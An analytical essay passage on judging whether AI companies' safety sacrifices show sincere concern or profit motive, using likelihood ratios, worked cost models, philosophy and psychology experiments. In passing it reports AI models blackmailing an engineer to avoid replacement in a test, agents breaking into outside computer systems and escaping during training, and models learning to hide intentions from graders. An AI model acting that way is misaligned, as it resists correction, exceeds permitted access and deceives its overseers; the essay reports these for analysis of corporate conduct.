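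A sacrifice is also better evidence about a company's motive if it looked unlikely to benefit the company at the time. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is informative mainly for this reason, whatever the company gained from it later.

A sacrifice that a company can't undo is harder to use as an experiment. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a month, and there is a 30 per cent chance that customers will reward it with $200 million over the year. A commercial company will try the precaution if it can stop after a month. It will spend $120 million if customers respond and $10 million if they don't, an average of $43 million for an average reward of $60 million. If it has to commit to the full year, it will spend $120 million for the same average reward, so it won't adopt the precaution. Anthropic could reverse its data rule for Fable, and changed it within three months.

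Helping a rival usually lowers the return too, because customers may switch to the rival. Suppose publishing a safeguard would earn Northgate $30 million in goodwill but let a competitor take $50 million of its business. If Northgate cared only about profit, it would keep the safeguard to itself. The exception is helping rivals avoid a danger that would hurt the whole industry. One company's disaster could bring strict laws for everyone, so even a selfish company may want its rivals to be careful.

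Observers should also consider who dislikes a sacrifice. Approval is part of what a company gets in return, so it gives up more when it angers the people it most wants to please. But most sacrifices have several audiences. For example, the refusal that angered the Pentagon also delighted consumers.

Leaders bear only a small part of their company's losses, so a sacrifice is better evidence of their motives when they bear the loss themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. That makes his refusal better evidence of his motives than most corporate announcements are of the motives of the people who make them. The Anthropic founders' pledges to donate wealth are also personal sacrifices, but not directly for safety.

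Finally, almost every precaution makes commercial sense up to a point. If Northgate would maximise its profit by spending $20 million on security, outsiders learn nothing about its motive until it spends more than that. They would learn a good deal if it spent another $30 million to save $5 million. Outsiders rarely know where that point lies, but they can look at what other companies do.

### Comparing companies in the same position

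If six in ten commercially motivated companies would perform an act, its likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, even if every sincere company would perform it. Nobody knows exactly which companies are commercially motivated, so the practical test is whether companies with no reputation for safety do the same thing when they face the same choice. Some of their leaders may be privately sincere, in which case the test understates how informative the act is.

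For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Meta took part even though it has never sold itself mainly on safety, so Anthropic's participation is very weak evidence of its motives.

However, comparing companies is only useful if they are in similar positions. An embarrassing report about a model would hurt Meta or Google less than it would hurt a company whose main product is that model. If one company takes a risk and others follow because customers or officials now expect it, the followers' acts are weak evidence of motive, but the first company's act may still be informative.

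### Publishing damaging findings

A company can save money by publishing bad news about its own models if the news is likely to come out anyway. Suppose admitting a fault would cost $100 million in sales, and a failed cover-up would cost $150 million. If outsiders have an 80 per cent chance of discovering the fault, silence costs $120 million on average, so a company that cared only about profit would admit it. If they have a 20 per cent chance, silence costs only $30 million on average, and admitting the fault is a sacrifice of $70 million.

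In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional office scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. This disclosure is modest evidence of sincerity at best. No American law required it, and outsiders might never have run the same test, but the result also made the model sound powerful and supported Anthropic's case for regulation. The next month Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and other developers, so it was no longer the only company embarrassed.

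The same admission meant much less in Anthropic's prospectus, because companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in a prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the company's warning that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to avoid it.

The break-ins of 2026 were much harder to hide than a laboratory result. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet while Hugging Face was investigating.

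Anthropic reported on 30 July that three Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, researchers had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave them internet access. The firm's staff or the systems' owners could have leaked the incidents. SB 53 might have required a report in some circumstances, but that report would have gone to the state of California, and the law is aimed at more serious incidents. The disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when journalists were looking for similar cases. Google disclosed its case only after a newspaper inquired. Anthropic's disclosure therefore probably has a likelihood ratio a little above 1. The ratio would be higher if the company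 had reported the incidents before anyone was looking for them.

Duller admissions can reveal more about motive. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, and that one training run had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also admitted that grading had put pressure on models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it intends. These admissions don't make Claude sound powerful, and they embarrass Anthropic in front of the safety researchers it wants to hire. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not have to disclose such facts. It may still have expected the same researchers to give it credit for candour.

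### Helping rivals

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company helped its rival find faults, but it got the same help in return and could present itself as open to scrutiny. OpenAI also used its announcement to mention that it had since launched GPT-5, with substantial improvements in several of the areas tested. Both companies probably gave up little in the exchange.

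Giving away a safety tool can also benefit the company that made it. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour. Rivals can use it too, but a developer whose tests become the standard has already prepared its own models for them. The developer also loses few customers by sharing a tool that detects dangerous behaviour. It would give up more by sharing a method that makes models noticeably better at following customers' instructions.

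Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published such a method in 2017, an early form of training from human feedback, which later helped make chatbots popular. But they had little idea what it would be worth, and publishing was then normal in the field, so by the comparison test, publishing it is almost no evidence about their motive.

OpenAI made a much larger promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It gave a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

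OpenAI could lose most of its business if it kept this promise. It gave up almost nothing when it made the promise, because it was then a non-profit with no product to sell, and the charter let it decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to building AGI. OpenAI has never publicly said that a rival meets these conditions. The promise would become strong evidence of its motives only if OpenAI gave up customers or staff to keep it.

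### A promised cost that nobody paid

An unenforceable promise can cost a commercial company less than it costs a sincere company. Suppose a pause in training would cost $5 billion, and a company that promises to pause has a 10 per cent chance of one day having to. A sincere company intends to keep the promise, so its expected cost is $500 million. A commercial company plans to break it and accept $300 million in reputational damage, so its expected cost is $30 million. If the promise attracts recruits and goodwill worth $50 million, the commercial company makes it and expects a profit of $20 million. A sincere company that doubts it could afford the pause might refuse to promise. Commercial companies may therefore be more likely than sincere ones to make an unenforceable promise, which would give the promise a likelihood ratio below 1.

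Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It removed this promise from its safety policy on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Pete Hegseth at the Pentagon. Under the new version, it would consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said dangerous abilities had proved harder to measure than it had hoped, and governments had been slow to act. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said stopping would not have helped anyone. In June, according to Tom's Hardware, the company took the same position again, saying it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did so too.

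A sincere company could believe all of this, but Anthropic's main argument applied just as well when it made the pledge in 2023, because it already had rivals who would have carried on without it. By 2026 its models were more dangerous and its sales far larger, so the pledge was more likely to apply and would cost more to keep. A commercially motivated company would have wanted to drop it at about that time.

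If a sincere company had a 40 per cent chance of dropping the pledge in those circumstances and a commercial one had an 80 per cent chance, the removal would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5. It would lower an observer's confidence that the company is sincere from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. These chances are guesses, and someone convinced by the argument about careless rivals would put them closer together. Anthropic announced the change openly, but SB 53 would have required a commercial company to do the same.

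A sacrifice that a company makes without having promised it is better evidence of motive. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei said at the stock market listing that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. That was only another promise until the company delayed its next model later that month.

### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. How much evaluators can reveal depends on what they are allowed to see and who decides what they publish.

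| Evaluators and company | People and access | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each for three weeks, with access to code, documents and some staff | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data over about 11 weeks and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had, and whether findings depended on it |
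| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months, with defined limits on access | Public reports; Apollo may explain the limits on its work |

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the first arrangement, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the last. METR's new team at Anthropic still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's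 approval to publish.

Admitting outside evaluators exposes a company to leaks and embarrassing findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't share everything with the public. Outside evaluation could also help AI companies avoid stricter laws, since CNA notes that they present it as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. The companies choose their own evaluators, and Reuters found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

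Anthropic's choice of METR is better evidence of its motive than its decision to have an evaluator. METR (2026) had concluded in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A company that only wanted approval would have looked for a more lenient reviewer. But OpenAI also invited METR back after METR and Redwood had found holes in its monitoring, so Anthropic is not the only company to return to a reviewer that criticized it.

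On 5 November, METR published its first big report since the pledges. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study had begun well before the commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The report therefore doesn't test the new publication terms, though it does show how Anthropic handles scrutiny.

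METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave more detail on the finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

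METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public wording was defensible but more comfortable for Anthropic than the private version, and readers would not have known this if Anthropic had denied METR access.

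Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to make faster progress. A company sincerely concerned about safety and one with commercial motives would both have made those cuts, so the redactions are weak evidence of motive. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, which is a point in Anthropic's favour. If METR complains that Anthropic has hidden a danger instead of a trade secret, that will be strong evidence against the company.

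The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's listing. Investors may have liked the finding, although it was unflattering, because Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that helps to build better AI. The finding was most awkward for Anthropic with people who wanted the company to slow down.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He also noticed that OpenAI cited the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that week over 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. A company with purely commercial motives would probably have signed similar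 agreements in that position.

### Eleven acts compared

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. "Near 1" means a likelihood ratio below about 1.5, which would raise an observer's confidence in a company's sincerity from 50 per cent to at most 60 per cent. "Modest" means 1.5 to 4, which would raise it to at most 80 per cent, and "high" means anything above 4. Anthropic appears most often because it has claimed the most safety sacrifices. Multiplying its ratings together could overstate the evidence, because one hidden benefit, such as a reputation that attracts staff, could explain several of its acts.

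| Act | Gross cost | Main private benefit | Informative features | Ratio and reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google keeps its chatbot LaMDA from wide release before ChatGPT | An early lead in chatbots | Protects its main business from embarrassing mistakes | None clear | Near 1: caution suited a company with so much to lose | Records showing that managers expected a profitable launch and stopped it for safety |
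| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Possibly ChatGPT's place in the consumer market | Trust of cautious businesses | Little publicity at the time; it could not recover the lost months | Modest: leaders may not have foreseen the market | Its 2022 sales forecasts |
| Anthropic cuts off Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars in sales, by its own account | Protection from copying | Officials seemed unlikely to reward it | Modest: the loss was real, but so was the threat of copying | Its estimate of what that protection was worth |
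| Anthropic endorses SB 53 before it passes, 2025 | Hostility from the White House | A law it already largely followed | Displeased federal officials; rivals held back | Modest: waiting would have been safer | Evidence that it expected the law to hurt a competitor |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | About $570 million in expected profit, on the middle estimate | New subscribers and recruits | Return looked unlikely; angered a major customer | High: the threats were severe, and xAI reportedly accepted the terms | A forecast from that month of a large gain in sales |
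| Google and Meta give METR access to internal models, early 2026 | Staff time and some risk of leaks | Goodwill and free expert testing | None clear | Near 1: four companies did the same | Proof that one of them gave much more access than the others |
| Anthropic publishes faults in its own training and monitoring, August 2026 | Criticism from safety experts | Credit for candour | Displeased an audience it courts | Modest: nothing obviously forced out this much detail | Discovery that it left out worse faults |
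| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its best models, September 2026 | Up to 11 days of work | Better security and less risk of another escape | Went beyond repairing the run that failed | Modest: a narrower pause was possible | Whether other companies kept training after similar incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The profit it would have added before its replacement arrived | Avoids selling an unreliable product | None clear | Near 1: the faults would have annoyed customers | Evidence that trial customers preferred it to GPT-6 |
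| Anthropic gives METR employee-like access, October 2026 | Risk of leaks and of damaging reports | Political standing | Committed before rivals; chose a known critic | Modest: it gave up its veto, but can still redact | How it responds when METR disputes a redaction |
| Anthropic's founders pledge 80 per cent of their shares | About $16 billion each at the offer price | Status and influence over good causes | Leaders pay personally; some gifts are final | Near 1 for safety: bigger gifts also need a higher share price | Proof that founders accepted a large fall in their wealth to make a model safer |

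## Mixed motives and the cynical reading that nothing could refute

The leaders of a company can care about safety and also expect to profit from it, and outsiders may be unable to tell which motive led them to act. Kant described this problem in his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), using the example of a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else. Honesty is the shopkeeper's duty, but it is also good for trade, so Kant says that fair prices are not enough to make us believe the shopkeeper acts from duty. They don't prove that he is selfish either, although Kant goes on to treat him as if he were.

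Kant thought duty was easier to recognise when no other motive would lead to the same act. He imagined a kind man whose grief has left him with no sympathy for others, but who still helps them because he ought to. The philosopher David Velleman contrasts a shopkeeper who is honest to attract customers with one who would like to short-change people but refrains only because it is forbidden. Kant thought we could never be certain that someone acted from duty, even in such cases, because people who examine themselves as strictly as they can may still miss a selfish motive.

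### Present, sufficient and necessary motives

A motive is present if a company's leaders have it at all. It is sufficient if they would have acted on it alone, and necessary if they would not have acted without it. The table applies these terms to Northgate's refusal of a contract that would have earned it $100 million. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Expected return | Value leaders place on the safety gain | Sufficient motives | Necessary motives |
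|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | Profit | Profit |
| 120 | 150 | Profit and safety, each alone | Neither |
| 60 | 50 | Neither | Profit and safety |
| 20 | 150 | Safety | Safety |

In all four cases, Northgate's leaders care about safety and the company refuses the contract. A critic who shows that refusing was profitable has shown that profit alone would have been enough reason to refuse, as in the first two rows, but not that the leaders didn't care about safety.

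Admirers can make the opposite mistake of assuming that leaders who care about safety would have refused without the money. In the third row, the refusal proves that the leaders care about safety, because they would not have refused for the money alone, but their concern would not have been enough without it. To predict what Northgate will do when caution is no longer profitable, a customer needs to know whether concern for safety was sufficient by itself.

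### How much a company must care

A scale can replace the simple model's two types of company. Let *s* be the value of the harm to the public that an act prevents, and let *w* be the amount the company would give up to prevent one dollar of that harm. A company with a *w* of 0 is purely commercial, and one with a *w* of 1 cares as much about the public's losses as about its own. With a gross cost of *c* and an expected private benefit of *b*, the company acts if

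b + w × s ≥ c

If it does act, observers can work out the least it must care:

w ≥ (c − b) / s

Suppose Northgate's refusal costs 100 and prevents 1,000 in harm. If Northgate expected to get 40 back, *w* is at least 0.06, so it would give up at least 6 cents to spare the public a dollar of harm. If it expected 90 back, *w* is at least 0.01. Observers who know only that Northgate expected between 40 and 90 back can conclude only that *w* is at least 0.01.

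If the expected return was 120, the formula gives −0.02. Every company passes that test unless it wants to harm people, so a sincere company and a cynical one would both have refused. Repayment is therefore not evidence of bad faith. In an earlier example, an observer who did not know the return went from 50 to 73 per cent confident that a company was sincere. If the observer then learns that the act paid for itself, that confidence should return to 50 per cent and no lower.

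The result also depends on how much harm the company thought it was preventing. On the middle estimate, Anthropic expected its refusal of the Pentagon's terms to cost $430 million after benefits. If its leaders thought the refusal would prevent $10 billion in harm, their *w* was at least 0.043. Their *w* was at least 0.43 if they thought refusing would prevent only $1 billion in harm because another supplier would replace Anthropic. They may also have thought taking part would be wrong even if refusing prevented no harm. That motive is closer to Kant's idea of duty, and the formula doesn't include it.

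The greater a company says a danger is, the more it has to give up to show that it cares about preventing it. If its leaders believe a precaution would prevent $100 billion in expected harm and they give up $100 million for it, they have shown only that *w*, the weight they give that harm relative to the company's money, is at least 0.001.

A precaution that a company declines sets an upper limit on its *w*. Suppose Northgate expected a return of 60 from refusing the contract, so that its *w* is at least 0.04. It then turns down a precaution that would cost 200, return 50 and prevent 2,000 in harm. The net cost would have been 150, so its *w* must be below 150 / 2,000, or 0.075. Together, the two decisions place *w* between 0.04 and 0.075.

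Any company that cares about the public to a limited degree will make some sacrifices and decline others. Scott Rutter, a retired army officer, overlooks this in Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026). He points out that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms but agreed to missile and cyber defence work, and that it sells products its chief executive expects to destroy many jobs. He calls this "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". His examples are better used as upper limits on how much Anthropic cares, and only where its leaders agree that the work they accepted does harm. They may think, for example, that missile defence protects people.

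### Explanations that fit every outcome

On the cynical reading, self-interest explains every safety act by an AI company. In The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand*, the journalist Jack Poulson suspects that the Pentagon dispute was a marketing strategy that also let Anthropic's employees "still feel welcome in liberal circles". His suspicion could be true, but records of what Anthropic's leaders expected could disprove it. A cynic makes the claim impossible to refute by explaining away whatever the company does, and people who think well of a company can protect their own view in the same way.

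| What the company does | Cynical explanation | Charitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a small loss for safety | Cheap marketing | A sign of good intentions |
| Accepts a large loss for safety | Better marketing | Proof of good intentions |
| Releases a powerful model quickly | Greed | Careful developers must stay in front to have influence |
| Raises billions from investors | Greed | Safety research is expensive |
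| Drops a safety promise | The truth coming out | The promise had stopped making anyone safer |

Each explanation may be right in a particular case. But someone who always has one ready learns nothing from the company's behaviour, because they would have reached the same conclusion if it had done the opposite.

Suppose a cynic says that refusing the Pentagon was such good publicity that a purely commercial company had a 90 per cent chance of refusing. Such a company then had only a 10 per cent chance of accepting the terms. If a sincere company had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, it had a 20 per cent chance of accepting, twice that of the commercial company. The cynic would therefore have had to treat acceptance as evidence that Anthropic was sincere. Few cynics would have done so, which suggests that they don't believe the 90 per cent figure.

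### Psychological egoism

Philosophers have long argued over a similar claim about individuals, psychological egoism, which holds that each person's only ultimate aim is their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) considers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. An egoist can reply that the soldier did what he most wanted, so he was serving himself. But that reply protects the theory by making it true of every possible action, so the soldier counts as no less selfish than one who pushes someone else onto the grenade.

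Most philosophers reject egoism, largely because of arguments Joseph Butler published in 1726, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*. Butler pointed out that people get satisfaction from something only if they already want it. If an AI company's leaders feel proud of protecting the public, they presumably care what happens to the public. But an egoist can answer that the leaders enjoy the power of being the protectors.

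The psychologist Daniel Batson looked for situations in which selfish and unselfish people would behave differently. For an experiment published in 1981, he and his colleagues recruited 44 women from the University of Kansas, according to Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023). Each watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. The researchers encouraged half of them to feel empathy by saying Elaine had values and interests similar to their own. They also told half of each group that they could stop watching soon, and the rest that they would have to see all the shocks.

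People who help only to end their own discomfort should leave when leaving is easy. Among the women with little empathy, 18 per cent helped when they could leave soon, compared with 64 per cent when they could not. Among those with more empathy, 91 per cent helped when they could leave soon and 82 per cent when they could not. Each group had only 11 women, but Batson tested other selfish explanations in later experiments. People with high empathy helped just as often when they thought nobody would know, and their mood depended on whether the other person still needed help, not on whether they had provided it themselves.

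*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) called the results "impressive support" for the view that empathy makes people want to help others for those others' sake. The method has since attracted criticism. In many of these experiments, researchers told some people to imagine another person's feelings and others to remain objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* cites later evidence that the first instruction may do little to raise empathy, while the second lowers it. An egoist could also say that people with high empathy helped because they expected to go on feeling bad otherwise, though researchers could test that too.

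A similar test for AI leaders would be how they react when a rival solves a safety problem first. Leaders who want the public to be safe should welcome the solution and adopt it, even if that makes their own company less distinctive, while those who mainly want credit would be less pleased.

### Versions that could be wrong

The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a weaker theory, "predominant egoism". It allows that people are unselfish on rare occasions, typically when the sacrifice is small and the benefit to others is large, or when they are helping friends, family or a favourite cause. Evidence that people often make large sacrifices for strangers would refute it.

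Cynics about AI companies could make their view testable in the same way. For example, they could claim that no leading AI company will knowingly accept a loss of more than 1 per cent of its annual revenue for safety, after counting every benefit it expects within three years. Without the time limit, a cynic could always say that the reward is still to come. For Anthropic, with $35 billion of revenue, 1 per cent would be $350 million. One decision that a company went ahead with despite an internal forecast of a larger loss would refute the claim. The Pentagon refusal does so on the middle estimate, but not on the low-cost estimate.

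The charitable reading, that a company acts out of concern for safety, needs the same treatment. It is easiest to abuse when a company is racing. The journalist Karen Hao reports that in 2019 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued for making its language models larger as fast as possible but not releasing them immediately, so that getting ahead would leave time for caution later. Anthropic has since given a related reason for staying near the front, that a leading company can influence the others. Someone who accepts such a reason at every stage will never conclude that the company should have slowed down.

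Three predictions would make the charitable reading testable for Anthropic.

- *Racing:* if its main rivals verifiably slow down, Anthropic will slow down too, as it said in June 2026 that it would. Carrying on at full speed would count heavily against the company.
- *Fundraising:* as revenue grows, spending on safety research that doesn't improve the product will grow at least as fast.
- *Dropped promises:* when Anthropic abandons a costly commitment, it will replace it with another that is about as costly to keep.

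Anthropic did poorly on the third prediction when it replaced its pledge to pause training with a much weaker one. Its November delay counts in its favour because its rivals had not agreed to wait. Nobody outside the company can yet check the second prediction, and the situation covered by the first has not arisen.

### How people judge mixed motives

People often judge a good deed with a selfish motive more harshly than a selfish act that helps nobody. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, found this in several experiments. In one, 145 adults read about a shop owner who spent millions to improve his company's reputation, either by giving to charity or by advertising. Some also read a reminder of what he could have done instead. Everyone then rated him from 1 to 9 on questions such as how ethical he was and how much they liked him. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted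 altruism effect*, repeated the experiment with 501 Americans.

| Study | Charity | Advertising | Charity, with reminder | Advertising, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and Cain | 5.70 | 6.34 | 6.53 | 5.49 |
| Alcala and colleagues | 5.28 | 6.76 | 6.56 | 5.58 |

Without a reminder, people rated the owner lower for giving to a children's hospital than for buying advertisements. The reminder reversed this. Newman and Cain think people compare a donor who profits with one who gives selflessly, but don't compare an advertiser with anyone. In another of their experiments, a man helped out at either a homeless shelter or a coffee shop to impress a woman. People who read only the shelter story thought him less moral than people who read only the coffee shop story did, but those who read both rated him about the same in each.

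This harshness can hurt the people the good deed would help. Newman and Cain asked 93 adults to imagine choosing between a fundraiser who charged a small flat fee and one who raised more but kept a percentage. Those who imagined running a charity gave up about $173,000 on average to avoid the second fundraiser, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a corporation. A customer who rejects a careful AI company because it profits from caution could similarly end up with a less careful one.

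People judged a real company less severely. Newman and Cain told 206 adults about the clothing company Gap, which had promised half the profits from certain products to fight disease. People who read only about the donation rated Gap's morality at 7.12. Those who also read that Gap kept the other half rated it at 5.93, about the same as the 5.86 from people who read nothing about the donation. But they liked Gap less than the people who read nothing about the donation did (5.16 versus 5.74).

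*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) offers an explanation based on six experiments with 4,732 people. It argues that people reserve praise and trust for good deeds that require a sacrifice, so a company that seeks praise for a profitable deed seems to be cheating. In one experiment, 601 people read about a resort owner who cared only about money. They rated his morality at 6.53 if he cleaned a beach for his guests and advertised the cleanup, 6.98 if he cleaned it quietly, and 7.15 if he renovated his kitchen instead.

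Disclosing the profit can remove the penalty. In another experiment by Hafenbrädl, people judged a drug company owner who was asking investors for money. She planned to give a medicine free to people in poor countries and also expected $7 million in profit. People rated her morality at 6.32 when she stressed the free medicine and did not mention the profit, and at 7.99 when she disclosed both. An owner who planned only to make money scored 7.45.

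People in these experiments were partly right. A company that calls a profitable precaution a sacrifice is misleading the public, which is a reason to trust its other statements less. But the precaution itself is no worse than doing nothing, and in the simple model it is not evidence for or against the company's sincerity. People were too harsh if they rated the company below a rival that took no precaution.

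The same habits can make observers too trusting. Gap was rated much higher when the description didn't mention that it kept half the profits, although readers could have inferred this from its giving away the other half. An AI company may therefore get credit for a sacrifice it never made if its returns are harder to see, as when a precaution makes recruiting easier. A company that admits it profits from a precaution can also win too much trust, because the admission shows some honesty but doesn't show that the company would take an unprofitable precaution.

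The participants rated short stories, and in several cases the researchers told them the motive. Observers of AI companies have to guess the motive, so their reactions could be weaker or stronger.

### Divided companies

A company has no single motive when the people who run it disagree. Suppose Northgate's seven directors vote on refusing the contract. Three support the refusal for safety reasons, two support it because they expect good publicity, and two oppose it. The refusal passes five to two, though neither group of supporters has a majority. If the next refusal would bring bad publicity, the two who wanted good publicity will vote against it and it will fail four to three. Outsiders may conclude that Northgate has stopped caring about safety, even though none of the directors has changed their mind about safety.

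A company can also employ sincere people and still behave exactly like a commercial one. Suppose Northgate's safety staff propose ten precautions to protect the public, each costing $10 million, and the finance department approves the four that will each bring in at least that much. The staff can truthfully say they proposed those four to protect the public, but the company's *w* could still be 0. Outsiders would learn much more about the company from the six rejected proposals, and what each would have cost after benefits, than from interviews with the staff who wrote them.

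### Convenient beliefs

Profit can also change what sincere people believe. Kant noticed that people tend to argue against strict duties and make them "better suited to our wishes and inclinations". In the formula, this bias changes *s*, the harm that leaders think a precaution would prevent, but not *w*.

Suppose Northgate's leaders have a *w* of 0.05 and are considering a precaution that would prevent 1,000 in harm. If they judged this correctly, they would accept a net cost of up to 50. But they have persuaded themselves that it would prevent only 400, so they will accept at most 20. If the net cost is 30, they turn the precaution down with a clear conscience. To outsiders, they look the same as better-informed leaders with a *w* of 0.02, who would also accept at most 20.

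Anthropic argues against pausing on its own and for staying near the front. Both arguments could be correct, but they also allow it to keep selling leading models, which has made its staff rich. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and Meta have similar reasons to underestimate the danger of their own models. Asking any of them whether they are sincere won't reveal this bias, because they would honestly say yes.

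Outside reviewers could look for bias by checking whether a company's mistakes tend to go in one direction. Suppose they find ten errors in its risk estimates, and eight of them make its models look safer than they are. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, eight or more would fall on that side only about 5 per cent of the time.

METR made two criticisms of how Anthropic reported on automated research in 2026. Both point in the same direction, but they are not independent because they concern the same subject. One was that the public report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic's private estimate was higher, so careful wording explains the understatement better than self-deception does.
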